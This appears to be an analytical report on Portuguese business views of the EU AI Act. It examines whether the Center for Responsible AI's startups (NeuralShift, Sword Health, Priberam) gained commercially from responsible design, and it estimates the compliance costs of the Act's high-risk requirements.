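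Defenders of the Act objected more to the other changes than to the dates. Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act* opposed the Commission's plan to delete Article 49(2), which requires a provider to register an Annex III system even if it decides the system is not high-risk. Registration lets outsiders see which companies have exempted themselves. The letter's signatories welcomed Parliament's and the governments' defense of this safeguard. In Portugal, the union SINDETELCO (2026) supported simplification but saw the AI Act as protection for workers, and urged the government to oppose moving sectoral laws out of its scope. Companies considered the Act's overlap with those laws duplication.

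Open letters mostly attract people who want something changed, so they are a poor guide to what companies in general think. The Bertelsmann Stiftung study, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil-society groups in autumn 2025, found broad support for the Act's objectives but concern about how it would work in practice. The sample was small and the researchers chose it for variety, but the findings are close to the view in the Center's letter.

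### Portuguese executives

Of the Portuguese business figures who have discussed the Act, Pedro Cunha, head of legal at Bright Pixel, is the closest to the Center. Bright Pixel is the investment arm of Sonae, one of the consortium's large companies, and owns part of Feedzai, one of its startups. Cunha warned against excessive barriers and said in Lusa's *Perfect AI regulation impossible* (2026) that "we cannot yield to the temptation of wanting to regulate every detail". The Act covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, but he thinks it leaves unclear how humans should oversee them and who is responsible for what they do. Clarifying this would require adding to the rules, which is in tension with his warning against regulating every detail.

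Vasco Portugal, head of the Portuguese startup Sensei, which equips checkout-free shops, was relaxed about the Act. In an interview carried by The News, he compared it to the traffic rules that became necessary when cars replaced horses. He accepted it as long as it did not make European companies less competitive, which he said would lead them to become American. Diogo Mónica, the founder of Anchorage, which operates in the United States, was more worried. In March 2024, Expresso (2024) quoted him warning that the Act's wording left so many blanks that entrepreneurs might stop founding AI companies in Europe. In the same article, Goreti Marreiros, president of the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence, said the industry had needed legislation to set limits.

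Two foreign executives who spoke to Lusa took a similar middle position. Srini Kasthoori of the American firm DXC Technology wanted protective barriers that were not overdone (Lusa, *AI law must allow innovation, be effective*, 2025). Ivo Ivanov, who runs the internet-exchange operator DE-CIX, called for clear rules and accountability in high-risk applications, and for targeted, internationally coordinated intervention (Lusa, *AI risks must be taken very seriously*, 2026). A defender of the Act could agree with nearly all of this, since the Act already puts most of its duties on high-risk systems.

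Dimas's call for "pragmatic" rules sounds much like these remarks, but people in the debate use the word for different things. The Champions wanted "pragmatic avenues for regulatory simplification". SMEunited used it to praise a delay, and Cunha used it to argue against excessive detail. The executives of 2023 made the request most like Dimas's without using the word. They asked for a process that could continuously adapt the rules to "the rapid pace of technological development", and proposed replacing detailed law with principles and an expert regulator to achieve this. Dimas may want the same, or he may want only what the Center asked for in 2023, a more flexible Annex III.

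He was also more doubtful than the 2023 executives about international rules. They wanted a binding framework with the United States, while he thought even an international supervisor would be very difficult to create. Neither the 2023 executives' letter nor "Stop the Clock" includes a complaint like his about public tenders.

Neither Dimas nor any company in the Center signed those two letters. Most of the signatories came from France, Germany and the Netherlands, so the organizers may not have asked anyone in Portugal to sign. Dimas has not publicly supported or opposed a pause, and he has not said whether the Omnibus went too far or not far enough.

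## What the Center's products show about responsible design as a business advantage

The Center has a commercial argument for responsible AI as well as an ethical one. Spelled out in full, it has four steps:

1. The risk of serious mistakes keeps AI out of fields such as health care.
2. Responsible design lowers that risk.
3. Buyers therefore trust the product and are readier to pay for it.
4. A company that already works this way can meet the law at less cost than its rivals.

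The Center has stated the first two. In the founding announcement, Unbabel gave the example of translating clinical documents, where reducing errors would endanger fewer lives and could speed up vaccine trials. Henriques and colleagues, whose paper Dimas co-signed, made the same two points about the life sciences in general. The claim about trust comes from one of the startups, Priberam, whose web page about the project, *NextGenAI*, lists "Improving trust with transparent and fair AI" among the aims. Dimas also told Lusa that trust had helped a startup to grow, but he credited that trust to a law firm, not to the product's design.

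The claim about cheaper compliance is an inference. Dimas does not seem to have made it in public, and the Center and its members explain competitiveness in other ways. Henriques and colleagues expected an advantage to come from research groups solving hard problems for the startups. In Unbabel's 2023 press release, Vasco Pedro, then its chief executive, credited the size of the investment. In its position letter, the Center for Responsible AI treated some planned duties as handicaps, including the safeguards for foundation models, which it called "a big financial burden". The Center does not argue in the letter that a duty can cost careless companies more than careful ones, though it can.

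The claims about trust and compliance are also in tension. If hospitals prefer careful products, a careful company gains even without a law. Once every seller has to meet the same standard, being careful no longer sets a company apart, and its remaining advantage is that it may comply more cheaply. The law can still help careful companies if buyers cannot judge an AI system for themselves, because an official assessment is harder to fake than a marketing claim.

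Dimas gave Lusa three examples in July 2026. They are not a test of the claim about compliance, since the Act's main high-risk duties had not yet started. He also offered no comparison with similar hospitals or law firms that didn't use the products. At most, the examples can show whether trust and responsible design plausibly helped.

### NeuralShift

NeuralShift makes Affine, an AI tool that searches legislation and case law. Dimas said the company had "basically started" at the Center and was growing tenfold a year, on its way to 1 million euros in annual turnover. If turnover grew tenfold to reach 1 million euros, it would have been about 100,000 euros the year before, so a few large customers could account for most of the increase.

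According to Dimas, the law firm VdA's involvement established trust in the technology, and NeuralShift could then expand across the country. There is some support for this. VdA (2025) announced in March 2025 that the entire firm would get Affine, and said that trust built since 2022 had led it to adopt the tools step by step. This may well have reassured other lawyers. But VdA was also NeuralShift's partner in a publicly funded consortium and had worked with the startup for years before the rollout. Companies often come to trust a supplier this way, whether or not its product is especially fair or explainable.

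A customer outside the consortium gave a different reason, the product's usefulness. In *Melo Alves integrates AI into its legal practice*, Tiago Melo Alves, who runs a small criminal-law firm, told Paiva that Affine combined public sources with the firm's own documents and found information that its lawyers might have missed.

Rival tools have also found customers. Iberian Lawyer's *The legaltech shift* reports that the Portuguese startup Legau works with PLMJ and other law firms, and that the Swedish company Legora has developed tools with Morais Leitão. A third competitor, Mowly, is expanding from Portugal to Spain, Brazil and Macau, according to Iberian Lawyer's *SPS-Barrilero partners with AI platform Mowly*. None of the three was in the consortium, so Portuguese lawyers were clearly buying such tools whether or not they carried the Center's name. Without the three companies' sales figures,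 it is impossible to say whether NeuralShift grew faster.

Regulation explains little about Affine, because the Act treats AI that helps judges research and interpret the law as high-risk, but normally not tools for law firms. Public money probably mattered more, since INESC-ID describes research on legal language as a critical component of Affine. The most likely explanation is that Affine is a useful product in a growing market, with VdA as a valuable first reference.

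### Sword Health

Sword Health's pilot is the most striking of the three. Dimas told Lusa that about 200 patients at São João Hospital had recovered at home after surgery or a stroke, and that their wait for physiotherapy had fallen by 97%. When Sword extended the pilot to Cova da Beira, some patients who would have waited two years could start within 10 days.

These figures measure how long patients waited for treatment, not how well they recovered. São João could also have shortened the wait by hiring enough physiotherapists for 200 more patients. To credit the AI, one would have to know how many patients a physiotherapist can treat equally well with and without it. Crediting responsible design would require comparing the product with a similar one built without such design.

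Dimas also said that the patients had access to telerehabilitation "for the first time in Portugal", which is hard to reconcile with Sword's history. According to CompassList's *SWORD Health*, a public hospital in Leiria began introducing the company's therapy in early 2018, for up to 300 patients. (CompassList says they had a heart-rhythm disorder, apparently misreading "AVC", the Portuguese abbreviation for stroke.) Dimas may have meant something narrower, such as the first use of a newer product. Either way, Sword was working with a Portuguese public hospital four years before the Center existed and three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

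The state has also been interested in buying such a service since at least February 2023, when SPMS, the health ministry's shared-services body, consulted the market about telerehabilitation, as its *Consulta Preliminar ao Mercado DAG/CNTS Nº 3/2023* (2023) shows. By June 2026, Sword had an agreement to offer its physiotherapy through all public hospitals and health centres, according to Lisboeta News' *Sword Health to provide AI physiotherapy in public hospitals* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by ECO. Patients pay nothing, and doctors prescribe the programme with an ordinary health-service code. Public purchasing therefore explains much of the product's spread in Portugal. The agreement also complicates the complaint Dimas made about public tenders two weeks later, although Sword, worth more than a billion dollars, is not a typical startup.

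Responsible design may still have helped Sword to win over doctors. Sword Health's *Rehabilitation for your patients*, a web page for doctors, stresses that a dedicated physiotherapist delivers each programme and that a specialist-led clinical team oversees it. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a doctor would also want to hear about it before sending a patient home with an app, so good design is also good marketing here. But doctors wanted supervision long before EU law required it. CompassList also names among Sword's clients a large American rehabilitation provider, which had no European rule to satisfy.

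### Priberam

Priberam's tool helps hospital doctors code clinical records by assigning a standard code to each diagnosis. Dimas said that it raised doctors' productivity in this task by 100%, which means a doctor can code twice as many records in an hour. The total time saved depends on how much of the working day doctors spend coding. If coding takes 5% of a doctor's time, doubling the speed frees 2.5%. Dimas gave no figure for accuracy, and correcting errors later could cancel out the time saved.

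Priberam emphasizes responsible AI in its marketing more than the other two companies do. Its product page, *Bring the focus back to your patients*, lists "Responsible AI" first among the things that set the tool apart, and the company defines the term as sustainability, privacy, explainability and fairness. The page adds that a clinic can run all the models on its own premises. A hospital can check this before it buys, and has good reason to care, because patients' records then need not leave the building. Running the models on site is the design choice in the three cases most likely to have helped a sale, though privacy law and ordinary caution would deserve at least as much credit as the AI Act.

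The tool does paperwork, so it is a weak test of the idea that risk keeps AI out of health care. An interviewee in the newsletter of the drug-industry association Apifarma (2025) said that administrative uses face no great regulatory barriers and that the real challenge begins with clinical ones. Hospitals might have bought a good coding assistant anyway. Unlike an ordinary competitor, Priberam also had a share of the grant, research from INESC-ID, and a hospital in the consortium willing to try the product.

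### Targets and results

The consortium as a whole came close to most of its targets. The targets below come from Unbabel's 2022 and 2023 announcements, except the number of patents, which Dimas gave to Lusa. The results also come from Dimas, except the number of jobs, which Henriques and colleagues counted two years earlier.

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 21 by 2025 | About 18 by July 2026, plus Green Score, which concerns the energy efficiency of AI models |
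| Master's degrees and PhDs | 132 | 139 |
| Patents | 20 | 25 |
| Skilled jobs | 215 | 163 by June 2024 |
| Investment | 78 million euros | 66 million euros by March 2026 |
| Sales | 250 million euros of exports by 2030 | 39 million euros of turnover, estimated for 2027 |

The 139 degrees consist of 94 master's degrees and 45 PhDs. The official project sheet from INESC-ID aimed for about 80 master's degrees and 50 PhDs, so the consortium exceeded its total target by producing more master's degrees than planned. The number of PhDs is still surprisingly high, because a doctorate usually takes about four years and Henriques and colleagues counted only 40 master's and doctoral degrees in progress in June 2024. Some of the 45 PhD students had probably started their research before the Center could have had much influence on it.

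Dimas called Sword Health the main driver of the patents. The patents are evidence of invention, mostly at one company that was already successful, but they provide little evidence of whether the inventions are fair or explainable.

The two sales forecasts are not comparable. Turnover includes sales in Portugal, which exports exclude. The 39 million euros cover a single year, while the 250 million are probably a total for all years up to 2030, although Unbabel did not say so. INESC-ID's project sheet gives a lower target of more than 217 million euros in exports, without specifying a year.

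By a rough calculation, meeting the original target would require turnover to grow by about a third every year from 2027 to 2030. This assumes that the 250 million is a running total, that sales before 2027 are negligible and that the consortium exports everything it sells. If Unbabel meant 250 million in 2030 alone, turnover would have to grow by about 86% a year. Growth of a third a year is ambitious but possible for young software companies, while 86% would be exceptional.

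Dimas told Lusa that "we are already seeing a return on this investment". That is premature, because he was citing sales the companies had yet to make, and sales are not profit. The totals also can't show whether responsible design gave the companies a business advantage. Comparing the Center's results with those of some of the other business consortia that Portugal funded through the same recovery programme would be a better test than comparing them with the Center's own plans.

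### What compliance costs, and whether buyers reward it

The most useful cost estimate dates from 2021, when the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies modelled the Commission's first draft of the Act. They estimated that for a high-risk system that cost 170,000 euros to develop, meeting the requirements would cost about 29,000 euros, or 17% of the development cost, if the company did none of the necessary work already. A company without a quality-management system would spend another 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up and about 71,000 a year to maintain it. These figures come from a model of how long each task should take, not from companies' accounts, and the law has changed since. Still, they suggest that organising a company for compliance can cost far more than making one product compliant, which is a problem for a startup with only one product.

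More recent work describes the burden without estimating its cost. Interviewees for the Bertelsmann Stiftung study said the AI Act's overlap with other laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery, was a particular difficulty. ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, asked lawmakers to put AI duties directly into the existing rules for such products, without lowering safety standards, so that small firms would not have to prove the same thing twice. The complaint about duplication is credible because it comes both from interviews and from a lobby group that was not asking for weaker protection, but such complaints cannot establish what an average small company pays.

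Claims about whether buyers reward compliance are mostly predictions. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), predicts that early experience with the Act will give European firms a "first-mover" advantage as suppliers of responsible AI. It also warns that fragmented markets and a shortage of late-stage investment offset Europe's strengths. TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August* describes a more specific mechanism. Large companies already ask suppliers for documents much like those the Act requires, so proof of compliance may become a condition of business and public contracts before any regulator imposes a fine. This is plausible, but if every bidder must meet that condition, meeting it lets a company compete without giving it an advantage over the other bidders.

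*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* compares AI with aviation and pharmaceuticals, and argues that regulation made innovation possible in those industries. Few people would board an aircraft or take a new drug if nobody had checked it. The comparison supports the idea that safety rules can enlarge a market. It doesn't show that small companies get much of the gain, and bringing a new drug to market usually takes more money than a startup has. ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026) notes that businesses were still warning about compliance costs in March 2026.

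Goreti Marreiros of the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence made a more modest comparison in Expresso. She said that certification takes effort but does not stop companies from developing medical devices, and that they have to ensure conformity from the design stage. Her remark comes closest to the Center's argument and is easier to defend than a promise of higher sales. It implies that designing for the rules early is better than doing so late, but it does not imply that the rules are good for business.

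### A health startup under the Act

Suppose a startup in Porto makes an app that guides patients through exercises after knee surgery. A camera tracks their movements, and AI decides when to make the exercises harder. The startup sells the app to hospitals as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. The startup is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, and the Act's requirements for such systems will apply from August 2028.

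The startup must work out how the app could hurt someone, for example by making a patient bend a swollen knee too far, and reduce that risk. It has to check that its training data cover the people who will use the app, including older patients who move differently. A physiotherapist must be able to see the AI's decisions and overrule them. The startup also has to test the app's accuracy and security, make it keep logs, write a technical file and instructions for the hospital, run a quality-management system and pass the assessment. After launch, it must monitor the app and report serious incidents.

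In the 2021 estimate, accuracy and robustness cost about 10,700 euros, human oversight 7,800, documentation 4,400, information for users 3,600 and data checks 2,800. A startup that had designed its app responsibly would already have done most of the testing, oversight and data work, worth about 21,000 euros. It would still have paid for that work, so its saving over a careless rival is only the extra cost of doing it late, such as filming older patients after the model is finished and then retraining it. That extra cost could be large or trivial, depending on what the rival has to redo.

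The quality-management system would probably cost less than the 2021 estimate suggests. Medical-device law already requires one, so the startup can extend what it has, and a small independent company may use the Act's simpler version. Small firms and startups will also have free access to regulatory sandboxes, as the lawyer Luís Neto Galvão pointed out in remarks published by SRS Legal. The startup still has to pay the outside body that assesses the app, and its founders will spend time on paperwork instead of the product.

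As a rough calculation, if the Act adds 100,000 euros in costs in the first year and each hospital contract brings in 40,000 euros a year after the cost of serving it, the startup needs three extra contracts to recover the money within a year. A company with four hospital contracts would have to grow by three quarters to do that, while one with fifty could absorb the expense without winning any more.

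These must be contracts the startup would not have won otherwise. Rivals with a similar new product need the same assessment, so passing it gives no advantage over those that also pass. The startup gains if the assessment persuades hospitals that had refused to use AI, if competitors fail or arrive late, or if buyers outside the EU value a European approval. Its early work also has to match the technical standards, because if these turn out to require different tests, the startup will pay for testing twice.

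A careful startup's most awkward competitor may be an older product. The exemption for systems already on the market would cover an app launched before August 2028, though medical-device law would still apply to it. A startup that launched in 2029 would bear the full cost of complying with the Act, while the older app would never have had to comply.
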